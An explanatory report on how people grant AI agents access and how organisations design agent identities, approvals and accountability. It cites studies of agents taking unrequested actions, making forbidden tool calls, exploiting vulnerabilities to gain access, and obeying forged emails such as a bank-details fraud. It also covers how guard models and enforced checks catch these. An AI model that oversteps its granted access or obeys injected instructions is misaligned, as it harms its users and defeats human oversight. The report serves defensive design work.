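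Wu and colleagues also asked participants directly how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more chose "always share" somewhat more often, but trust did not have a strong effect on their permissions overall. This is evidence against the idea that people grant access mainly because they attribute judgement to the agent, although general trust in AI tools is a crude measure of what people believe about a particular agent's judgement.

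### Approving actions that nobody requested

Salerno and colleagues cite Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group approved or refused every action, one at a time. For a second group, a model allowed eight safe actions and left the other ten for the participant to decide. A third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

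The table gives the percentage of prompts that participants approved for the seven actions nobody had requested.

| Action | Approved every action | Automated review first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
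| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People in Salerno and colleagues' experiment approved about half of the prompts they saw (371 of 745). The group with its own rules approved most of the overreaching actions (133 of 245), while the other groups approved a minority. Salerno and colleagues write in their summary that people explicitly approved most of the overreach, but this is true only of the group with its own rules.

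The third group's rules did little to protect it because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. Its approval rate is somewhat misleading because participants saw no prompt for actions they had set to "never", so the rate excludes many of the most cautious decisions. But even counting the actions that "never" rules stopped, this group blocked only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action by hand. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan can't tell whether this happened, because the experiment did not record why participants approved actions. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

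Fatigue is a poor explanation for these approvals. The session took about 11 minutes, and people with their own rules saw an average of 11 prompts, while those who had to decide on every action saw 18 and refused more. Participants must also have considered each action rather than always deferring to the agent, because they nearly always let it call the airport but usually refused to let it announce their absence publicly. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. The assigned task didn't include travel insurance, but a person may be glad to have it, particularly when the $12 isn't real money.

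### The 93% approval rate

Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users as evidence of approval fatigue. The figure comes from one sentence in an Anthropic engineering post by John Hughes, which doesn't give the number of users or prompts counted or the period covered. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a higher figure, 97%, again with no details of the sample. Both posts promote a feature that replaces most prompts with automated review, so the company had a reason to present manual approval as weak, though the numbers may still be accurate.

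Approval rates are very weak evidence of trust, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless. Suppose that 3 in every 100 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests, one who catches a seventh of the dangerous ones would approve more than 99%, and one who approves everything without reading would approve 100%. The first and last differ by only three percentage points. Without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal, nobody can tell whether a 97% approval rate reflects careful or careless review.

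A careful user might also approve a doubtful command because she has backups, or because the agent is working in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can't damage anything else. The rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

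One of the two better measures in Anthropic's post is how often users reject the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is 39% of the time. This is some evidence against the idea that users click "allow" because they respect the agent's judgement, since they would then presumably accept more of its plans. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command, and may be easier to read.

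The other measure comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with fatigue or habit. But even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue from earlier prompts can explain only a small part of the failure. Those who approved it may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may have assumed that the agent had a good reason. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake wouldn't harm their own projects, so they had less reason to read closely. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve commands without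 properly reviewing them, but it can't show what the testers thought of the agent.

### Fatigue, habit, haste and poor visibility

Developers' accounts support several explanations that don't involve crediting the agent with judgement. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept requesting similar ones. Another said he had three hours to deliver some work and read none of it because he could test it later.

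*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar accounts from 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Some believed that passing tests guaranteed the agent's code was correct. The paper concludes that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is roughly how the rational worker in *Delegation and Verification under AI* would behave.

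Poor visibility can keep users from knowing what they are approving, even when they have plenty of time. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said he couldn't really perceive what his agent's sub-agents (agents that it starts to do parts of a task) were doing. In the survey, 62.6% doubted that agents always do what they claim, even though 73.0% felt they fully understood their agent's behaviour. More information might not help, since 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of it.

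Habit is the hardest of these to separate from attributed judgement. About 32% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. That may be a sensible response to a good record. But users are attributing judgement to the agent if they assume that, because it has edited files well for months, it will also recognise the one edit it shouldn't make. Users may never consider which of these they are doing. Once approving becomes automatic, their opinion of the agent may stop affecting what they approve, because they no longer think about it.

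People seem to grant access mainly according to what the action is, whether it fits the task, and how much trouble it would be to check. Their belief in the agent's judgement probably contributes, especially when they have stopped watching an agent with a good record, but none of these studies isolates its effect. An experiment could. If people approve dangerous actions mainly because of fatigue, they should refuse more of them when shown fewer prompts. If the main cause is that they can't tell what a command does, plainer descriptions should lead to more refusals. Telling people that an agent has a history of carrying out harmful instructions should change their decisions only if they had been relying on its judgement or if the warning makes them read more carefully, so the experiment would also need to measure how long they spend on each prompt.

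The motive matters less for the danger. A developer who switches off permission checks because they irritate her may have no opinion about her agent's judgement, but she has made that judgement one of the few things protecting her files, along with her backups and any limits on what the agent can reach. By the missing-safeguard test, her setup depends on a human quality she never meant to attribute to the agent.

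Nearly everyone in these studies was deciding about their own computer, code or personal data, and could change their mind at the next prompt. An administrator who creates an invoice agent's account on a finance system may make one decision that covers thousands of payments, and may never see a prompt. None of these researchers set out to study such administrators.

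## How access is designed: agent as employee, as extension of a user, or as owned software

The administrator who sets up the invoice agent has to decide whose permissions it will use. She can give it its own account and manage it like an employee. She can let it act with the permissions of whoever is using it. Or she can register it as software that belongs to a named person and receives a separate permission for each task. Many companies mix these designs.

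Suppose the finance manager forwards an email to the agent and writes, "Correct this supplier's bank details." The email gives a new account number and may come from the supplier or a fraudster.

| | Agent as employee | Agent as extension of a user | Agent as owned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The agent's own permanent account | The manager's login or token | A permission for this one change, which soon expires |
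| What the software checks | Whether the agent's role may edit supplier records | Whether the manager may edit supplier records | Whether someone approved this number for this supplier |
| What the log records | The agent changed the record | The manager changed the record | The agent changed the record, for the manager, with a named approver |
| Who has to explain it afterwards | The agent's supervisor | The manager | The human owner and the approver |
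| Human quality assumed | A professional's judgement, proved by experience | The manager's own discretion | Very little in the agent, but attention in the owner and approver |

A forged email passes the checks in the employee and extension designs as easily as a genuine one. The owned-software design at least gives the approver a chance to phone the supplier.

### What staff permissions leave out

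Staff often have much wider access rights than their jobs need, and this usually works. A finance manager can change the bank details of every supplier, although she might need to do so only twice a month. The company accepts this because she uses discretion, she could lose her job for redirecting a payment, and a colleague would ask why she was editing forty records at midnight. These safeguards are not part of the access rules, so an agent given the same rights gets the access without them.

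*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, observes that identity systems assume people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. It also warns about rules that require two parties to authorise an action. If one agent changes bank details and another reviews the change, the check is weaker than it would be with two people, because agents built on the same model could easily fall for the same forged email, and neither will casually mention a suspicion about it as a colleague might.

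### The agent as employee

BNY, a New York bank, has gone further than most in treating agents as employees. Its chief executive says in Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) that each agent has a login and an email address so that it can "essentially operate as a human would". Microsoft, which supplies BNY with software, counts nearly 140 of them. Each has an avatar, an employee number and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

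One of these agents corrects vendor addresses on cross-border payments. It uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom or South Africa, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Microsoft reports that a validation that used to take five or six minutes now takes under 30 seconds. That figure comes from a supplier describing its customer, and it measures speed, not safety. Microsoft itself attributes the agent's trustworthiness to its narrow scope. Ordinary software with the same scope and reviewer would presumably be about as safe without an avatar.

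Microsoft's system for managing agents' identities, Entra Agent ID, also offers an optional user account for "digital employees" that need mailboxes, chat and a place in HR systems. Microsoft sensibly bars these accounts from holding a privileged administrator role and from having a password, though no company would impose the password restriction on a human employee.

The agent can also have a manager. According to Microsoft, the manager can request more access for the agent but cannot modify or delete it, even though colleagues would naturally ask the manager about a mistake such as a wrong bank account.

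Microsoft warns that audit logs record these accounts' actions as user actions, so an investigator has to look up the account to learn that it belongs to an agent. Microsoft has added log fields that can mark the actor as an agent, which should help investigators who know to look for them.

Some designs that treat agents as employees include promotion. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) defines four levels of access and "deliberately" gives them human titles. An Intern can only read. A Junior prepares actions for a person to approve. A Senior acts and then notifies someone, and a Principal works autonomously within its domain. The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry association, and its text also promotes MassiveScale.AI, a company that offers training and certification in the framework.

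The invoice agent could change bank details without approval once it became a Senior. To become one, it would need at least four weeks as a Junior, with people accepting more than 95% of its recommendations and no critical incidents. The framework lists the 95% as an acceptance rate in one place and as accuracy in another, but the two can differ because reviewers with approval fatigue will accept many inaccurate recommendations.

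A more basic problem is that a good record is weak evidence of how an agent handles rare events. Suppose that 1 in 500 requests to change bank details is fraudulent. An agent that accepted every request as genuine would still be right 99.8% of the time, which is above even the 99% required of a Principal. If it handled ten requests a week for four weeks, there would be a 92% chance that none was fraudulent, so it could be promoted without ever having handled a fraudulent request.

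Adversarial testing, in which testers send the agent forged emails, would be much more informative. The framework requires it only for promotion to Principal, by which time the agent has been acting without approval for at least eight weeks.

The employee design assumes that good conduct on routine work predicts good conduct in unusual cases. That assumption is often reasonable for clerks, but the company needs to test it for an agent.

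### The agent as an extension of its user

The extension design is the easiest to set up because the manager's account already exists. The agent signs in as her or uses a token that the finance system can't distinguish from hers. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one program use an account on another, and their extension covers trading one token for another. Impersonation can be limited in scope or time, but while it lasts the finance system treats the agent as the manager.

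Companies can end up treating an agent as an extension of a user without choosing to. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that using OAuth for agents without modification leads either to impersonation or to fixed API keys that grant too much access. Agents that work through a user's web browser also act as that user, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that outside services often can't detect that an agent is involved.

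The design has advantages. The agent can't do anything the manager couldn't do herself, and if she asked for the change, it seems fair to ask her about it. For sorting her inbox, giving the agent a separate identity might add little more than paperwork.

An agent that acts as an extension of a user inherits her permissions, but those permissions suit a person with her discretion. She may know that a supplier's accountant is called Ruth and never marks anything urgent. The agent inherits her access to the supplier's record but not this knowledge. An AI coding agent had similarly inherited an engineer's broad permissions before an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025.

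Because the log gives only the manager's name, she can't easily show that she asked for one correction and the agent made three.

### Tokens that name both agent and user

A delegated token solves that part of the problem by naming both parties. When the manager asks for the correction, the agent's software sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing her and the other the agent. The server validates them, applies the company's policy and issues a new token. Its "sub" (subject) field names the manager and its "act" (actor) field names the agent. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity while representing her. If one agent passes the work to another, the "act" field can record the chain.

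Naming the agent doesn't by itself limit what it can do, so the company needs a separate rule for that. Graeber explains in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* that in Entra, an agent acting for a user gets only the permissions they both have. If the user can edit supplier records and approve payments, but the company has only given the agent permission to edit the records, it can't approve payments for her.

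Graeber's article for the security company Red Canary also shows how much investigation it still takes to trace an agent's actions. In his test, an agent sent an email to an outside address on his behalf. The mail log contained his name and the agent's identifier, but the network address belonged to Microsoft. He had to match the entry with two other logs to find where the request had come from and which permissions the agent held. Then he had to infer from a pair of fields that the agent had been acting for him, because Microsoft doesn't label such sessions.

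An investigation that crosses company boundaries could be even harder. In the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. Official standards bodies are working on the same problem.

Cancellation is another weak point because, under Jones and colleagues' standard, cancelling the manager's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the one the agent received in exchange. This would hardly matter with their example token, which lasts one minute. But if the company issues tokens that last a month, the agent could keep acting for a manager who has left.

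### The confused deputy

A token that names the manager and the agent may still fail to stop the fraud, because it doesn't identify the fraudster who supplied the account number. The manager asked for a correction and the agent had permission to make one, but the fraudster had no authority over the record.

Security engineers use the term "confused-deputy problem" for cases where someone without authority gets a program that has authority to misuse it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Engineers gave its compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write files in a directory called SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

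Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the request came from the compiler, which had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed it. The compiler overwrote the billing information.

Hardy's account of who is to blame is useful for anyone investigating an agent. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody gave the compiler wider permissions. The compiler had authority from both its user and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular file.

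His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file. He had none for the billing file, so he couldn't have made the compiler write to it.

The invoice agent is easier to confuse than the compiler, because any sentence in an email might influence what it does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that information can inform a decision without granting authority. The agent may take the number it proposes from an email, but even an official-looking email can't authorize it to enter that number.

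A capability for one supplier's record would protect all the other suppliers, but the agent could still enter the fraudster's number in that record. To prevent this, the permission must also restrict which number the agent can enter.

### The agent as owned software

Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that binds a user's approval to an exact description of an operation. For the supplier, it could work like this:

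1. The agent drafts the change, giving the supplier, the old account number and the new one.
2. A person phones the supplier on the number already on file, then approves that draft.
3. A separate program, which holds the credential for the finance system, checks that the request matches the approval and makes the change.

The agent never holds the credential. If another email leads the agent to try a different number, the request no longer matches and the program rejects it.

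*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a more flexible version. One token describes the agent, and another, signed by the user, authorises it to act for her within stated limits until an expiry date. The protection depends on the limits and expiry date she signs. A six-month token for "managing suppliers" would recreate much of the design that treats the agent as an extension of the user, though with better records.

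The company also needs someone to answer for the agent between tasks. Microsoft requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor, who decides whether the agent is still needed and can disable it. A technical owner, who manages its settings and credentials, is optional. The sponsor can also be a group, and every member then has a sponsor's rights. If a group of forty people sponsors the invoice agent, its members may not feel individually responsible for it.

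This design requires the fewest assumptions about the agent. An agent with terrible judgement could draft a foolish change but couldn't carry it out. The company relies instead on the approver to phone the supplier, and on the owner to notice if the approver stops calling.

This approach also takes the most work because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone grants it authority. Correcting one bank account is an ideal case because the operation is known in advance, but the steps needed to "sort out our dispute with this supplier" are not. Even with expiry dates, a payment that the agent queued while its permission was valid may go out after someone has withdrawn the approval, so the finance system has to check again when the money moves.

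### Instructions and enforced limits

A company can add the rule "never change bank details without phoning the supplier" to any of these designs. If it puts the rule in the agent's prompt, the model processes it along with the rest of its input, such as an email from someone insisting that the matter is urgent. If it builds the rule into the finance system, the software blocks the change until someone has recorded the call, whatever the model outputs.

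In *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake*, an article for the business software company Workday, Scott compares an agent's standing instructions to an employee handbook. But most clerks refuse to pay fraudsters because they understand what the rule is for and know that somebody may notice if they break it, not because of a handbook. Scott does put some limits outside the model, such as a "digital badge" that authorises refunds only under $50 and would work even if the agent had never seen a handbook.

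Instructions help, sometimes a great deal. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the task agent, Claude Sonnet 5, made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of risky test episodes when it hadn't received the policy, and in about 13% to 15% when it had. The lower rate might be good enough for drafting emails, but a finance department couldn't accept it for payments.

How much it helps to give an agent written rules varies with the model and the rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that adding the policy to the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. With the policy in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke it in 25% of these cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), six rules about handling data barely reduced how often the agent received data it should not have (from 55.1% to 52.1%). Adding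 an enforced boundary between the agent and its tools reduced this to zero.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested what enforcement adds when the agent already has the policy in its prompt. Their software turned written policies into fixed checks on each tool call. Among calls that changed something, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in an airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a retail test. The number of permitted changes in the airline test fell only from 119 to 113, so the improvement there didn't come from blocking everything.

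The starting figure of 66.3% is probably high for a current agent. The agent tested used a small open-weight model, and the figure depends on a strict reading of a rule about asking customers for confirmation. A looser reading gives 36.8%. Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed the software, so an independent test would be useful, but the direction of the result is hardly surprising.

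Enforced rules fail when they are wrong. Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules, and one draft required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, which blocked the tools it needed for authentication. In a banking test, another rule allowed payments only to payees the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. None of 288 attacks moved money to the attacker's account, though in eight the agent sent the payment to a known payee instead.

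The same banking rule blocked a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, as is normal when a new supplier sends its first invoice. A company with this rule would need a person to register each new supplier, which adds work, though many finance departments would want that anyway.

Michael and Roesner found that many products use a second AI model to check the agent. This guard model can catch things that nobody wrote a rule for, but it also makes mistakes. In *AgentPolicyForge*, a guard model trained to catch violations still missed about 8% of them. A company that counts a guard model as a safeguard is still relying on a model's judgement of risk.

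### Onboarding and offboarding without accountability

It is still a good idea in several respects to manage agents somewhat like employees. Mountstephen (2026), in *AI agents are acting like employees*, recommends treating them "in roughly the same way", by which he means giving them defined permissions, monitoring what they do, requiring extra authorisation for risky actions, and managing their access from creation to removal. This advice is mostly sound, but Mountstephen is an executive at Okta, which sells identity management, so his article is an example of the advice companies receive and not proof that it works.

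Even Dern, who rejects the comparison with employees, wants many of the controls used for them. In her hypothetical example, an agent that manages cloud computing costs has permission to create service accounts. It creates one whenever it needs more access and never removes any. Such an agent could create a dozen accounts in an afternoon, which few employees could do. Staff procedures are a good starting point, but reviewing an agent's access only once a year would be far too slow.

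None of the useful controls requires the agent to be accountable. An access review can find permissions the agent no longer needs, and probation can reveal bad behaviour, even if the agent has no wish to keep its job. But giving an agent a supervisor and a performance review doesn't mean the prospect of a bad review will make it careful. A commentary in SC Media distinguishes these controls from accountability, arguing that agents can't be held accountable and so need both their own identities and human owners.

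Offboarding is complicated because either the agent or its owner may leave. When an employee leaves, the company has to find out which agents she created, whether they are still running, and what depends on them. Shutting them all down could interrupt work such as invoicing, but leaving them running could preserve access that nobody is monitoring. Microsoft offers a workflow that automatically transfers sponsorship when a sponsor leaves or changes roles. This ensures that the directory lists a sponsor for the agent, but the new sponsor needs time to learn what the agent does before she can answer for it.

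When an agent has a staff-like user account, deleting the agent identity leaves that account in the directory, according to Microsoft. The account can't sign in, but it doesn't appear as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it manually.

### How organisations identify their agents

No survey has counted these designs directly. The most detailed figures come from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance report based on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents could choose more than one way their organisation represents an agent when the agent acts.

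| How the agent appears | Respondents | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| An application or workload identity (an identity for a running program) | 52% | Owned software, if someone owns it |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% | None of the three |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% | Employee or owned software |
| A human user's identity | 31% | Extension of a user |
| Unsure | 12% | – |

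Designing agents as extensions of a user is evidently common. Besides the 31% whose agents appear as human users, 23% said an agent's access typically follows the permissions of the person making the request, while 18% said it follows the agent's own permissions. Shared accounts are also common and may be the worst arrangement for an investigator, because the log identifies neither the agent nor a person.

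The survey didn't ask about job titles or permissions for single tasks, so a dedicated identity could belong to either an "employee" or owned software. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, 23% of managers said their company lists agents on its charts, but that doesn't show whether those agents have staff-like accounts.

Organisations rarely hold the user responsible, even though many let agents borrow users' access. When an agent does something unintended, 28% of Baron's respondents assign responsibility to security or IT, 25% to developers, 18% to a business or product owner, and only 6% to the person who started the agent. Another 15% don't know who would be responsible.

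Of the organisations surveyed, 32% said they could distinguish agents' actions from humans' *very* clearly. Baron's summary says the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" them, and SC Media repeated this. This most quoted figure is misleading because some of the 68% can presumably tell the difference fairly well, since 69% of organisations agreed that they can trace an agent's action to its context or initiator.

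Mountstephen cites a lower figure for separate identities, 22%, from Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing connections between programs. He doesn't give the question or the sample, and a difference in either could explain the gap between 22% and Baron's 36%.

Other surveys suggest that many companies lack the basics for any of these designs. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity vendor Strata, 44% of respondents used fixed API keys for agents, 43% used usernames and passwords, and only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents. In a separate survey, reported second-hand by SecurityBrief, 78% of organisations had no formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities.

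Aembit and Strata sell remedies for the problems their surveys found, so they had an interest in which questions were asked, even if the answers were honest. Some of Baron's most striking results, such as the 74% who agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, measure agreement with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. In addition, 18% of her respondents said their organisation used no agents, so some answers may describe plans or guesses.

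Few organisations seem to grant agents permissions for single tasks, which is the core of the owned-software design. The closest measure in Baron's survey is how often organisations replace agents' credentials. Twenty percent said they do so continuously or for each use, and a third didn't know.

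## Official guidance, law and court rulings on who answers for an agent

Official guidance on AI agents mostly recommends something close to the owned-software design, but very little of it is binding. If a company loses £48,000 to a forged invoice, a court may use the guidance to help decide what a careful company would have done, but statutes, contracts and earlier rulings determine who has to pay.

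### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

NIST does not yet have a finished standard for agents. Its February 2026 concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts a project like this. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles.

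Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have an identity that is separate from those of its users and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, humans should step in when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology can't yet satisfy all ten tenets. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives its status as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

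Booth and colleagues proposed linking agents to specific users to "maintain accountability for the actions of automated systems", which most naturally means the accountability of people. Commentators have used the term more loosely. Biometric Update describes each agent as "an accountable identity in its own right", and FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* claims that separate identities create accountability "for both human users and agentic AI". Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) goes furthest, telling security teams to treat agents as identities "with human-like qualities". But it then calls for an owner, a purpose, limited access and a planned retirement, all of which a company could also give to ordinary office equipment.

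This wording does little harm if the owner is real, but it would do a lot of harm if someone entered the agent's identifier in the owner's name field. Tracing an agent to whoever launched it also has a problem, because a clerk might start the invoice agent every morning with permissions that an administrator chose a year ago.

NIST assumes that agents have very little good judgement. In its August post, it warned that even a strictly limited agent may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up forgotten credentials to get more access. Booth and colleagues are more trusting in one part of the concept paper, where they ask how agents can log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way. But the invoice agent's statement of its intent would come from the same model that made the mistake. That statement could be false, and a tamper-proof log would not correct it.

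### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. It published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. In both versions, IMDA advises organisations that deploy agents and insists that humans remain accountable.

In the January version, IMDA holds the deploying organisation and the humans who oversee its agents accountable, and suggests how to divide the work. Leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and which data the agents can reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the policies and report problems. This is much better than declaring that "the business" is responsible, but it doesn't identify one person who answers for the invoice agent. IMDA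 also suggests that an organisation may need to tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. If the identity is tied to a supervising agent, an investigator has to keep tracing the links until she reaches a person. A department, like a sponsor group of forty, doesn't identify one accountable person.

IMDA treats an agent's use of its own judgement as a source of risk. In its list of risk factors, an agent that chooses every step for itself is more likely to go wrong than one that follows a set procedure. The invoice company's policy, under which the agent "will use discretion", instead treats the agent's judgement as a safeguard.

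IMDA relies on the judgement of human approvers, who should see a request before any payment, permanent deletion or other high-stakes step. It recognises that approvers are fallible, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has worked well before. It recommends short, readable requests, training in how agents typically fail, and regular audits of the approvals. In version 1.5, IMDA adds monitoring of how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, which would reveal, for example, a finance manager who approved two hundred payments at three seconds each.

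One of the new case studies shows how hard it is to apply such advice to access. Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, scored its own IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review them. Its agent handles 60% of the requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It never handles the riskiest 10%, which include changes to permissions.

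But the automated 60% includes "access requests". The agent proposes an action, the user confirms it, and a reviewer later audits a sample. The user wants the access, so her confirmation doesn't protect anyone else. IMDA's case study classes these actions as fully reversible, but withdrawing access, which takes an administrator seconds, doesn't undo what an employee has already learned, such as other people's salaries. Dayos presumably means minor kinds of access. However, the agent reads each ticket and decides how urgent and complex it is, so the design depends on the agent to recognise a request that isn't minor.

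IMDA gives sounder advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. It tells organisations to enforce human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt.

### The cybersecurity agencies and OWASP

The six cyber security agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate trust the agent less, since they want designers or operators to decide in advance which actions need approval. Vendors can make such advice sound stricter than it is. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post on the website of the access-control company Permit.io, says each agent "must" be a distinct principal, but the wording it relays from the US National Security Agency (NSA) is that developers "should" build agents this way.

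In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA (the US cyber defence agency) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. The practices cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that this definition treats actions caused by a malicious prompt as instructed, and so excludes them. Under this definition, the invoice agent that obeyed a criminal's forged email was following instructions. The same article also criticises the practices for offering little to outsiders whom an agent harms. That criticism seems fair, although the co-founder has a commercial interest in selling security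 services.

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The entry on identity and privilege abuse covers agents that inherit too much access from a user or another agent, or keep it after the task ends. OWASP recommends short-lived permissions for particular tasks. The entry on human-agent trust exploitation covers people who trust an agent because it is fluent, seems expert or explains itself well, and then take the harmful step themselves. One example is the finance manager who approved a doctored invoice on the agent's advice. This entry deals more directly with anthropomorphism as a security problem than any of the other texts do.

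| Text | Who answers | Main duties | Whose judgement it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's tenets, as summarised by Biometric Update | Whoever launched the agent can be traced | Separate identity, minimal and temporary access, protected log | Humans, when the stakes rise |
| Singapore's framework, by IMDA | The deploying organisation and the humans who oversee its agents | Allocate responsibilities, limit tools, require and audit approvals | Trained approvers |
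| The six agencies' guidance | Designers and operators set the approval rules | Decide in advance what needs approval, stop by default when uncertain | Designers, and the agent if it must notice its own uncertainty |
| OWASP's Top 10 | No particular party | Task-specific permissions, confirmation of risky actions, protected logs | Users who remain sceptical |

All four are voluntary. They could still have some legal effect if a company promised in a contract to follow them, or if a claimant's lawyer cited them as evidence of what a careful company does.

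### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on who answers for an AI system concerns an airline's bereavement discount. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. According to another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, the airline didn't grant the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

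Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are his, though people often attribute them to the airline.

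Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and caused Moffatt a loss when he reasonably relied on it. Rivers also saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received CA$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

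The ruling is sensible, but it supports much less than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, even in British Columbia. Air Canada offered little evidence or explanation, so a better-argued case might have tested the point harder. The chatbot could only give information and had no elevated access, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the airline had given it too many permissions or whether a supervisor should have stopped it. The invoice fraud would raise those questions, and it would also involve a criminal and a software provider, who had no counterparts in Moffatt's case.

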